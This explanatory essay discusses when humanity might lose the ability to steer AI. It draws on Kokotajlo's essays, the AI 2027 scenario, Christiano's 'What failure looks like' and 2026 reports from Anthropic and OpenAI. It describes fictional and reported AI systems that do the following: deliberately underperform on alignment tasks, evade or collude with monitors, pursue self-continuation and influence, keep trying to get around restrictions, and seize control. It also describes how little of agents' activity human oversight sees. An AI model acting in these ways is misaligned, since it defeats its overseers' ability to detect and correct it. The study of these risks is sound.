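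In the third example, AI is very capable only at persuasion. The factions with the most money and data have the best persuasion tools, and their quarrels take up so much attention that nobody can get governments or AI developers to take the risk seriously. The community of people working on AI risk might also fall apart or become worse at finding out what is true.

In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Kokotajlo predicted that persuasion tools would improve slowly and that defences would improve too, so collective judgement would get worse, but not massively. He did not rule out a more extreme decline, especially in a slow takeoff. Even a small decline would make society slower to notice and solve problems with AI, which would bring the point of no return closer but would not cause it alone.

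### Why world output is a poor guide

Christiano defines a slow takeoff in terms of world output, and other forecasters have used output to define the AI they are trying to predict. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, for instance, defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, published two months after his first essay, argues that people can't rely on economic statistics to tell whether there is still time, because the point of no return could come before growth takes off.

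He reasons that faster growth and the point of no return both result from AI capabilities, but they may depend on different capabilities and follow them after different delays. Suppose that AI able to speed up the world economy exists in year 5, but companies need six more years to build factories and displace established competitors. Growth then accelerates in year 11. AI able to cause a point of no return arrives in year 7 and needs only a year to do so. The point of no return then comes in year 8, three years before growth accelerates.

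Kokotajlo gave several reasons why the point of no return could come sooner. AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces to automate a large part of the economy, but a single system that secretly guided a political faction could be worth running at a million dollars a day. A misaligned system might not need to seize power. It could neutralise the people who want to restrain it, who in 2020 were a small group of researchers, by helping to convince the authorities that its safety measures had worked, as many respected people would probably already be saying. Economic growth could also stay low because rival superpowers kept their best AI for themselves.

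He cites the European conquests as a precedent. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, and other societies could do little to change who would dominate the world. Yet world output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and its growth did not pick up much until around 1850.

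In the discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a reader objected that growth was already speeding up by 1700. Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the most advanced countries would be a better measure, because growth should accelerate there first, but he thought most of his points applied to that measure too. He also warned against relying heavily on the analogy with the conquests, since nothing in them clearly corresponds to a failure of AI alignment.

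Regulation could further weaken the link between AI and economic growth. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* reports the view that governments will keep AI from transforming sectors such as housing and medicine. The world could then have very powerful AI tools without the growth that Christiano's criterion requires.

Kokotajlo therefore proposed judging the speed of takeoff by conditions in what he called the crucial period, the time leading up to the first major potential point of no return caused by AI. A takeoff counts as slower if people see smaller failures before catastrophic ones, the leading AI systems differ from one another and belong to many projects, far more people worry about the risk, and the world has already become strange. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 50 per cent chance that, before AI passes the point of no return, an AI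 disaster or near-disaster frightens people as much as the September 11 attacks or the start of the Covid pandemic did.

A takeoff can be slow by one of the two definitions and fast by the other. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government requisitions all the country's major computing centres and builds a human-level AGI that costs 10,000 dollars per hour of thought. The AGI soon neutralises its opposition, so the takeoff is fast by his definition. But the system is too expensive to transform the economy quickly. World output still doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition.

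Output has the advantage that economists already measure it. But Kokotajlo preferred a vague definition of the right thing to a precise definition of the wrong one, and thought the market value of the leading AI projects would be a better proxy. A more serious objection to his view is that AI has many more ways to be useful than to cause a point of no return, so some extra growth should come first. He replied that growth might not accelerate until AI had automated, say, 30 per cent of human tasks, and that those tasks could well include enough to cause at least one point of no return. He picked the 30 per cent only to make the argument concrete, so his reply leaves the order of events open, which is enough for his conclusion. He labelled *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* a "strong opinion, lightly held", and accepted that the point of no return could also come when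 growth accelerates, or years afterwards.

### Davis's objection

Zack M. Davis, who writes on the forum LessWrong, agreed that people have to act before an outcome to prevent it. But in his review of *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, he accused Kokotajlo of the mind projection fallacy, or mistaking a feature of one's own reasoning for a feature of the world. In Davis's view, a point of no return exists only relative to a set of interventions.

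Davis's example is a falling ball with a mass of 1 kg. When it becomes too late to stop the ball depends on what is available to stop it. Suppose there is a net that breaks if the ball's momentum exceeds some limit X. (Davis gives the limit in units of force, but his formula works for momentum.) If the ball starts from rest and air resistance is negligible, it gains 9.8 kg·m/s of momentum every second, so the net can stop it until X/9.8 seconds have passed. A net that holds 19.6 kg·m/s can stop the ball for the first 2 seconds, and one that holds 49 kg·m/s can stop it for the first 5. A ball dropped from 200 metres lands after about 6.4 seconds, and nothing special happens to it at 2 or 5 seconds.

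The point of no return for AI depends partly on what an actor can do to intervene. A research institute that can only publish papers will reach it earlier than a government that can close data centres. If the government starts listening to the institute, the institute's point of no return moves later, even though nothing about AI has changed. It would therefore be odd to work out the point of no return first and then use it to decide how much power to intervene an actor needs.

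Kokotajlo replied that he agreed and had never thought of the point as an objective fact. His essay had described it relative to a "we", which could be a group or even one person with some influence over the future. When the point falls depends as much on the choice of group as on the choice of intervention. Alexander's estimates, for example, are for humanity as a whole. Humanity can do anything that a few of its members can do, so its point of no return cannot come earlier than the one for people working on AI risk, and it may come much later.

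The interventions that count also have to be realistic. As another commenter observed, if anything physically possible counts, there is hardly ever a point of no return, because someone could always type in the code of an aligned AI.

Davis was not satisfied, because he thought that influence in the real world was too complicated to produce an identifiable point, and that finding one would be surprising. A future historian could record the day AI took over, but the date of the point of no return would depend on assumptions about what people might have done instead. He added that someone with Kokotajlo's pessimism and short timelines should think that people had already lost most of their influence, some of it when OpenAI launched and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not set aside his other research to work on alignment.

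Kokotajlo replied that he measured the loss against the group's present influence. Even if the group had far more influence five years ago, its point of no return comes when most of what remains is gone. This is a sensible rule for planning, since nobody can use influence they have already lost. But it makes the date depend on when the group measures its influence, which is a problem if influence declines gradually.

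### Influence that declines gradually

Kokotajlo acknowledged that people might lose their influence gradually, over several years, and that the loss might already have begun. Davis complained that Kokotajlo had treated this possibility as an afterthought, even though any single date could only approximate a gradual loss.

Suppose a group's influence halves every two years, so that after t years it has 2^(−t/2) of its current influence. If the point of no return is the loss of half that influence, it comes after two years. If it is the loss of nine-tenths, it comes after 2 × log₂10 years, or about 6.6. Two people could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about the date by more than four years. A four-year project started today would finish two years too late by the first threshold and more than two years early by the second.

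Alexander's estimates can give a sense of scale. He thinks that the risk of doom would be about 20 percentage points lower with a very good alignment team, which had plenty of computing power and years to work, than with a mediocre and hurried one. If a group could achieve a reduction of that size today, and its influence halved every two years, it could achieve the following later:

| Year | Share of present influence | Possible reduction in risk |
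|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20 points |
| 2 | 50% | 10 points |
| 4 | 25% | 5 points |
| 6.6 | 10% | 2 points |
| 10 | 3% | 0.6 points |

Even in year 10, after both thresholds, the group could make a difference worth having.

Measuring against present influence creates a further difficulty. In year 2, the group measures from its reduced influence, so the date at which it will have lost half moves to year 4. In year 4, that date moves to year 6. The group never reaches its point of no return, although by year 4 it has lost three-quarters of the influence it started with. It can avoid this by always measuring from the same starting date.

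A single date works much better if influence collapses suddenly. If influence stays near its present level until year 5 and then falls to 5 per cent within a month, almost any threshold gives nearly the same date. Kokotajlo's first example may involve such a collapse, because rival developers finish their systems within a short time. The money and persuasion in his other two examples would probably reduce influence more slowly.

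If influence declines gradually, it makes more sense to discount late results than to set a deadline. Influence that halves every two years falls by about 29 per cent a year, so a result that arrives a year later is worth 29 per cent less. Resources would have to grow by 41 per cent a year to make up for this, much faster than the effective altruism community has grown. Better knowledge might make up the difference. One commenter on Kokotajlo's essay pointed out that people will have less influence later than they do today, but will know more about what they have to do. This is also Ord's reason for delay. If better knowledge made a given amount of influence twice as effective every two years, it would exactly cancel the decline.

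### Hard and soft points of no return

By October 2025, another essay had divided the point of no return into two. The hard point comes when AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to prevent humanity from turning them off. This may require less than a decisive strategic advantage, since a system could perhaps keep itself running without being able to disempower everyone. The soft point comes when people could still turn the systems off but will not. The essay says the soft point will quite likely come first, is roughly as irrecoverable as the hard point, and gets too little attention. Systems that had passed only the soft point would not be prepotent in Critch and Krueger's sense, since people could still stop them.

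The author defined the soft point in two ways. A short post introducing the essay describes AI systems that people will not want to turn off, perhaps because the systems are too intertwined with the economy, the military, geopolitics or romantic relationships. The essay itself describes systems so powerful that too little geopolitical will remains to turn them off, although doing so is still possible in theory. Either condition can hold without the other. A government might be able to ban a chatbot that millions of people love, while several governments might all want to turn off their military AI but each refuse to go first.

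One commenter thought the soft point had clearly already passed. Another mentioned GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew when it released GPT-5 and then restored for paying users because the public liked it. That fits the first definition better than the second, since nothing suggests that a government couldn't have had the model turned off. The episode also shows a limit of using the soft point to mark the end of alignment work. Developers regularly replace models, and a better-aligned replacement can improve matters even if nobody is willing to do without AI.

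A more basic objection is that political will can return. Governments may show no interest in restraining AI this year and a great deal in five years, in which case there was never a point of no return. The author replied that he meant an irreversible state, in which so many institutions are captive that hardly any independent will to govern is left. He believed that a single G20 country could once have made banning superintelligence a priority, but that this had become practically inconceivable.

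The objector could still easily imagine an effort to stop superintelligence. China's leader could order a study of how to stop it and then threaten other countries into negotiating. Mass unemployment could bring opponents of AI to power in a democracy, though the objector admitted that four years between elections is a very long time at the current speed of AI development. Any such effort could still fail if a small group built superintelligence anyway.

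If the will to turn AI off can return, how much the soft point matters depends largely on how long people have before the hard one. Suppose the will has a 10 per cent chance of returning each year. The chance that it returns within three years is then 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent, and within ten years it is about 65 per cent. The soft point would therefore usually prove final if the hard one came three years later, but usually not if it came ten years later. This assumes that governments can recover their independence at all, which the author doubts. It is hard to tell from current politics whether that doubt is justified, because a temporary lack of will looks the same as a permanent one while it lasts.

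The will to act is also of little use to people who do not know that anything is wrong. One commenter therefore placed the real point of no return where even those in charge can no longer discover that an AI system is misaligned, or can no longer act on the discovery. According to the commenter, this happens in one branch of the AI 2027 scenario when a misaligned system is declared innocent.

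## Control lost inside a developer before release: the AI 2027 scenario

A developer could lose control of AI before any public release by using its best model to build the next one. The model writes code, produces training data and grades the new model's behaviour faster than people can read, so people check a shrinking share of its work. If the model has goals its developer did not intend, it may pass them to its successor before anyone notices.

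Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) lists three conditions for this route: the system does some or all of the developer's AI research, it is highly capable, and it is misaligned and prone to scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals). Because scheming is covert, a developer could use such a system for research without knowing that it is misaligned. None of these conditions requires a public release or AGI.

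The best-known account of how a developer might lose control of its AI before release is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues. It is a month-by-month scenario with two endings, and it draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 because they thought it the most likely year for AGI, although their median estimates were somewhat later. They thought the events of that year could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster than in the story.

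### From automated coding to Agent-4

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that focuses on AI that can speed up AI research. AI 2027 measures the speed-up with a progress multiplier. If OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in three weeks without it, the multiplier is 3. The multiplier takes into account the time that experiments take, but not growth in computing power, which supplies about half of all AI progress and continues at its usual rate. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes total progress about (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 times as fast.

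| Date | Best model | Multiplier | What OpenBrain's researchers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Divide work into small tasks and supervise closely |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Manage teams of AI researchers |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Choose research directions and manage larger teams |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | Mostly struggle to keep up, though the best still add value |
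| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Barely follow the work |

OpenBrain does not release Agent-2, partly because its safety team finds that the model could probably survive and copy itself if it escaped. Few people outside the company know what it can do. Chinese spies steal it in February, and from then on anyone at OpenBrain who wants to slow down has to explain why China would not overtake the company.

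Agent-3 is better than any human at coding, and it no longer has to reason in words. Researchers could once read a model's reasoning in English, but now they have to ask the model for a translation or use crude tools to interpret it. AI 2027 considers this a turning point, and says that if the models that first automate AI research still reason in mostly honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story will be more hopeful.

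Human review is already limited by this time. People need several days to check one day of Agent-3's work, so Agent-2 does much of the monitoring. As honesty training proceeds, researchers catch Agent-3 in fewer falsehoods, but they can't tell whether it has become more honest or a better liar. OpenBrain plans to align Agent-3 with existing methods, verify the result, and use Agent-3 to align the next model. The verification is inconclusive, but the company goes ahead anyway. Britain's AI safety institute has a right to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain defines deployment as external use only, so the institute sees none of them.

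In July, OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of its internal model. By September it has Agent-4. A single copy is better at AI research than any human, and the company runs 300,000 of them at about 50 times human speed.

Agent-4 is misaligned because OpenBrain's training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and rewarded honesty only where someone could check the answer. Similar training had taught Agent-3 to do what looked good to its overseers, though it did not work against them. Agent-3 then helped grade Agent-4, but it was no better than people at telling good behaviour from behaviour that only looked good. Agent-4 ends up wanting to continue its research, gain influence and avoid shutdown, and it knows that OpenBrain wants something else. It doesn't try to escape, because it expects the company to let it design the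 next model.

### The evidence and the vote

OpenBrain finds signs that Agent-4 may be deceiving it. Agent-3 finds that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when its internal workings are slightly disrupted, as if it had been trying to do them badly. Detectors that look for deception inside the model give frequent warnings. Experiments on deliberately misaligned models also suggest that OpenBrain's methods could not reliably detect or remove any scheming by Agent-4.

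Each finding has an innocent explanation. The detectors are prone to false alarms, and the experiments show only what would happen if Agent-4 were misaligned. The less worried researchers add that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm on secure servers monitored by Agent-3. Agent-4 now runs the company's cybersecurity, however, which weakens this argument.

In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo, and the government sets up a joint committee with OpenBrain to oversee the company. The safety researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer, is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the "race" ending and 6–4 to slow down in the "slowdown" ending, a difference of two members' votes.

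In the race ending, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to accumulate power on its behalf, and OpenBrain begins using Agent-5 internally in November. The monitors are either obsolete or colluding with Agent-5. By December, Agent-5 is advising senior officials, most of whom talk to it for hours a day. OpenBrain releases it to the public in 2028. In 2029, Agent-5 strikes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart, and their joint successor kills almost everyone in mid-2030.

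In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate, so the copies must message each other in English, which weaker models can search for lies. The company brings in dozens of outside researchers, who question isolated copies about their earlier work and get contradictory answers. This is enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. OpenBrain then builds Safer-1, which reasons in readable English but is less than a third as good as Agent-4 at speeding up research. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can see how. By January 2028, they have used what they learned from it to train Safer-2, which is aligned and can help them check its more powerful successor.

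### Where the end markers fall

According to the authors, December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had "any plausible chance" of controlling their own future. In the race ending, the events that might mark the end of the critical period fall on either side of that month:

| Event | Date | Distance from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain adopts reasoning that people can't read | March 2027 | 9 months before |
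| OpenBrain announces AGI | July 2027 | 5 months before |
| Agent-4 emerges from training misaligned | September 2027 | 3 months before |
| The committee keeps Agent-4 in use | October 2027 | 2 months before |
| OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally | November 2027 | 1 month before |
| AI far exceeds the best humans at every cognitive task | December 2027 | Same month |
| OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public | By mid-2028 | About 6 months after |
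| AI kills almost all humans | Mid-2030 | About 2½ years after |

The definition of AGI makes little difference in this scenario. OpenBrain claims to have achieved AGI in July. The leaked October memo describes a system that can automate most white-collar jobs, which is close to Scott Alexander's definition, and by December AI meets even the strictest definition. Someone who used AGI as the deadline would be wrong by five months at most. Waiting for the public release of Agent-5 would make them about six months late, and waiting for an open takeover would make them years late.

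But the decision that separates the two endings comes during those five months. A reliable test for scheming might have changed two votes if it had been ready in September, two months after the AGI announcement. In the slowdown ending, researchers produce their first aligned model six months after the announcement. That ending would have been impossible if alignment work had stopped in July.

A reader might date the point of no return to the clearing of Agent-4, because after that those in charge can no longer find or act on its misalignment. The same reasoning would give other dates in other versions of the story. If Agent-4 had never come under suspicion, the point would have come earlier, when OpenBrain made the choices that let Agent-4 become misaligned and escape notice, such as spending too little computing power on alignment checks. In the slowdown ending, it could come later. If Safer-3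 were secretly misaligned, the point would come when it designed Safer-4 to serve its own aims.

Read strictly, the race ending does not quite fit this argument, because people have other chances after the vote. In November, China's leader offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, and the American president turns him down. In December, people could probably still cut the power if Agent-5 attempted an open coup. October fits as the end of the critical period for OpenBrain's safety team, which has no recourse after that, while December fits for the president. For alignment research, October seems the better date because, unless someone forces a pause, any new result has to go through OpenBrain, where Agent-4 already runs research and security.

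The slowdown ending is weaker evidence about what would work than the race ending is about what could go wrong. The race ending follows what seemed most plausible at each step. The slowdown ending was harder to write, according to a footnote in *AI 2027*, because it had to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. *AI 2027* does not recommend the slowdown ending as a plan.

### What developers reported in 2026

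AI now does much of the work of building AI at one leading developer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude, the company's model, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The higher figure in the headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* matches an estimate by Anthropic's leaders that includes scripts and experimental code.

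A share of code does not measure research speed. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the best model as without AI, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Neither number is a progress multiplier of the kind in *AI 2027*, because staff can produce four times as much and still wait just as long for a training run.

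AI models are still weak at choosing what to work on, and they seldom improve on a researcher's good choices. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful path and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how each session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time.

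In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. When Claude leads, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work is at this level or the one below, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude does not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

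Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to rate AI's work carries risks. Small rating errors can't explain a jump from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months, but the exact level means little until other companies publish comparable figures.

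The monitoring figures show more clearly how little people now review. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 of the roughly one billion actions that Anthropic analysed. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags one or two in every thousand, or roughly 100,000 a week. It sends about 50 of these to people, who therefore see roughly one record in every one or two million through this channel.

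Whether they see the right ones depends on how well the automated systems choose, and those systems have known limits. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its public website. Those bugs were ordinary mistakes, but a scheming model would try to avoid detection.

Anthropic takes the possibility of inherited misalignment seriously. Its co-founder Jack Clark has written that "each new version of Claude could be built by the version before it", according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). *When AI builds itself* describes a future in which the rare misalignment of today's models compounds with each generation, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. It presents this as one possible outcome of full self-improvement,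 which Anthropic says it has not reached and does not consider inevitable.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's researchers seem to work much like OpenBrain's in early 2027, directing teams of agents and checking samples of the results. These figures cannot show whether Anthropic's research is moving three times as fast, as OpenBrain's is by then.

### OpenAI's pause

A real developer has also faced a version of the committee's decision. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described how the company had paused internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models had stopped at a restriction and returned to the user, but this one was more persistent and often kept looking for a way around. Some of its individual steps looked acceptable, but together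 they led to results that nobody would have approved.

OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed these failures. The company noticed them because it was limiting and monitoring the model's use. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that tracks each whole session and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

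This is roughly what OpenBrain's safety team wanted in the autumn of 2027, and it went well for OpenAI. But OpenAI had much clearer evidence than OpenBrain has. In one case the model had written, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get past a check. Agent-4 leaves no such record, and its developer can no longer read its reasoning. The episode is good evidence that a developer can correct faults it can see, but little evidence about hidden ones, because OpenAI built its new tests from failures it had already noticed. The account also comes from OpenAI itself.

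A few weeks later OpenAI went further, after a more serious incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that its next model might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of "developing and testing" models internally grow with their capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company extended its monitoring beyond high-risk internal deployments and kept many workloads paused until it could move them to safer environments. OpenAI was now treating training and testing as stages at which control could fail, earlier than in *AI 2027*, where the developer loses control during internal deployment.

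### Whether the scenario is too fast

The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports several objections to *AI 2027*. The psychologist Gary Marcus called it a "work of fiction". Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, said that AI would need many more practical skills for such a scenario, and that enormous inertia in the real world would delay complete social change. Andrea Castagna, a policy researcher in Brussels, doubted that governments could simply fit a superintelligent military computer into strategic documents they had compiled over 20 years.

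Inertia of this kind would slow the last part of the story more than the middle, because the robot factories of 2028 and 2029 need permits, materials and willing governments, while Agent-4 only needs one company and a committee of ten to keep trusting it. Castagna's objection does apply to December 2027, when officials come to depend on Agent-5 within weeks. The authors answer that they have not assumed any extraordinary powers of persuasion. They think the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because many important people already want to believe that it is safe.

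A more damaging objection is that research may not speed up as much as the scenario assumes. Anthropic points to Amdahl's law, by which the slowest part of a process limits the whole, and says that human code review has already become a bottleneck. If AI made 90 per cent of research work instantaneous but left the other 10 per cent, such as waiting for experiments, unchanged, research would be only ten times as fast. A multiplier of 50 requires the unchanged part to be at most 2 per cent of the original time. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 10 to 50 between June and September, so Agent-4 would have to remove most of the delays that still held Agent-3 back.

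AI 2027 allows for such limits. In March 2027, OpenBrain's copies of Agent-3 are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but research goes only four times as fast. AI 2027 also expects very fast progress to run out quickly. If people would have exhausted a line of research in five to ten years, AI with a multiplier of 100 would exhaust it in 18 to 37 days. AI 2027 can't show that the limits are as loose as its later multipliers require, and it concedes this by giving a range of five times slower or faster.

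By July 2025, the authors had pushed back their median forecast for a superhuman coder by a year and a half. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner reported that they expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be "going somewhat slower" than in the scenario, and that his team's timelines had been longer than 2027 from the start. That update predates Anthropic's spring and summer figures, which show AI doing more of the research.

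A slower pace would give people more time between the events without necessarily changing their order. If everything in 2027 took five times as long, the announcement of AGI and the last chance of control would be about 25 months apart, and that last chance and the committee's vote would be ten months apart. A two-year alignment project that started on the day of the announcement could then finish just before the last chance of control. If everything happened five times faster than in the scenario, the announcement would come only one month before that last chance.

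Readers have also doubted that Agent-4 would let the committee restrain it. One author called this a good objection and suggested possible answers. Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but mediocre at office politics, or the committee might lock the shared memory before Agent-4 learned of the decision. If neither is true, the vote comes too late, and the last real chance to restrain Agent-4 was before OpenBrain put it in charge of its own security.

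AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up to the original scenario, revisits the assumption that OpenBrain can simply shut Agent-4 down. It also gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only a month behind, because AI Futures Project saw no single company pulling ahead at the start of 2026. With so short a lead, OpenBrain is more likely to be overtaken if it pauses. In the original slowdown ending, the government protects OpenBrain's lead by shutting down its American rivals' projects and selling OpenBrain most of their computing power.

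In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the team has since described a scenario it would prefer to either ending of *AI 2027*. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Kokotajlo also wants AI companies to be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *AI 2027*, outsiders learn of the case against Agent-4 only because someone leaks a memo.

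## Control lost while AI takes over more of the work: Christiano's account and a 2026 model

In *AI 2027*, the outcome depends on a committee's vote about one system inside one company. In Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), people lose control without any such vote, over a period of years, as companies and governments give more and more of their work to many AI systems. Christiano had in mind a takeoff slow enough for AI to spread widely before the crisis. He thought the same problems would arise inside an AI lab if the takeoff were faster.

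Christiano described a slow decline, which he called "going out with a whimper", and a sudden breakdown, which he called "going out with a bang". He expected the two to interact.

### Systems that pursue what people can measure

Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is harder, because no quick measurement shows whether the help worked. It is also easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. Machine learning widens the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not, because it can search an enormous number of strategies for whatever scores best.

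Institutions therefore pursue proxies that gradually diverge from what people wanted. Police forces reduce the number of complaints and make citizens feel safer, but eventually they do so by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Companies make profits, but eventually mostly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors still own the companies, but their advisers only manipulate them into thinking they influence the world.

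For a while, people notice these problems, choose better measures and ban the worst practices. As the system becomes more complex, these repairs become too difficult for human reasoning and require AI that also learns by trial and error and pursues something easy to measure. Eventually, millions of systems that each pursue a simple goal resist any large attempt at repair.

The critical period could end when people can no longer do the repairs themselves, or when repairs fail even with AI's help. The second is the better marker because, until then, alignment research could still make the AI that does the repairs more trustworthy. Afterwards, researchers might find a good technique but be unable to get anyone to adopt it.

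Either event would be hard to date. Christiano wrote that there may be no "discrete point where consensus recognizes" that things have gone wrong. In his account, people really would be getting richer for a while, and well-informed observers would disagree about whether the AI systems pursued worse ends than shareholders or corrupt officials do. A state that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily, which would discourage others from doing the same.

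This claim is about recognition, so a date might exist even if nobody knew it at the time. A historian with complete records might find the year when repairs began to fail. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) holds that researchers can fully observe a loss of control only after the fact, when nobody can reliably contain the system or shut it down. In Christiano's slow decline, even a later observer might miss the loss of control, because the systems that shape legislation would also weaken people's ability to see problems.

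The decline must also become permanent to end the critical period. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, examined how that might happen, for example if society came to depend on the systems or if those who profit from them blocked changes. But companies do repair products that billions of people use. YouTube's recommendation system began by maximising clicks, and the company later modified it to learn from human feedback. If people can usually repair deployed AI that does not seek power, the slow decline could stay recoverable for a very long time.

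A commenter on Clarke's post thought that even easily measured goals would lead to much more extreme outcomes if AI pursued them hard enough. An AI told to reduce crime might start with education programmes and less lead pollution, but no sharp line separates these from rewiring people's brains with nanotechnology. If so, the gradual loss of control that Christiano describes could also end abruptly.

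### Influence-seeking systems and correlated failure

The other part of *What failure looks like* concerns AI systems that try to expand their own influence. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that wants influence would also score well, because doing well in training is a good way to get it. Christiano did not know how often this would happen. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, but developers change their systems gradually, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a concerted effort to prevent it.

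At first, these systems would gain influence by being useful and looking harmless, for example by earning money for their owners or giving sensible policy advice. People can suppress them only while people understand more than the systems do. Once AI is more sophisticated than people, they must rely on AI to do the suppressing, and that AI may seek influence too. A later review of the essay described this as a treacherous turn (AI behaving well until it no longer needs to) that happens piecemeal across many systems in society.

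Eventually, society would be unable to recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together. Christiano thought such a failure would probably happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The shock causes a few systems to fail, their failure makes the disturbance worse, and more systems then face conditions unlike those they were trained for. Frightened people also make mistakes. The influence-seeking systems now have more to gain from controlling what comes after the catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate. They don't have to coordinate, so this resembles Joe Carlsmith's case of a short-term correlation advantage. People could not rebuild as they would after an ordinary disaster, because they would share the world with powerful systems that they probably could not get rid of.

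The critical period here naturally ends when society loses the ability to recover, which may happen before any failure. When that happens depends on events outside AI. Suppose people can run 60 per cent of essential services without AI today, and this share falls by 10 percentage points a year. To recover from a correlated failure, they need to be able to run 20 per cent in peacetime and 40 per cent during a war. In year 3 they can run 30 per cent, so they could recover from a failure in peacetime but not in wartime. An alignment project that finishes in the middle of that year would be in time only if no war had broken out.

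The example also shows that people could postpone the end of the critical period without any alignment work. If they kept the share at 40 per cent by maintaining manual alternatives, they could recover in either case. Christiano thought that a large, deliberate effort to reduce dependence on brittle machines would probably be necessary and might be very expensive.

He also described a version without open catastrophe. Armies, police forces and bureaucracies automate, and their leaders keep only nominal authority. One day a military leader gives an order and nothing happens. People could date the ignored order exactly, but they might have lost control of the army years earlier without discovering it, because nobody had given an order that the systems had a reason to ignore.

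In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano came closer to naming a marker. He said that "the ship has sailed" once people have created something like 100 billion AI workers and delegated all this work to them. Together, the workers would be much more powerful than humans and could stop any attempt to reverse the change. By then, most actors in the world would be AI workers that did not want it reversed. This marker depends on how much work AI does and how much power that gives it, not on when the first AGI arrives. It also has no sharp date, because no single additional worker would be decisive.

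### How the definitions fit

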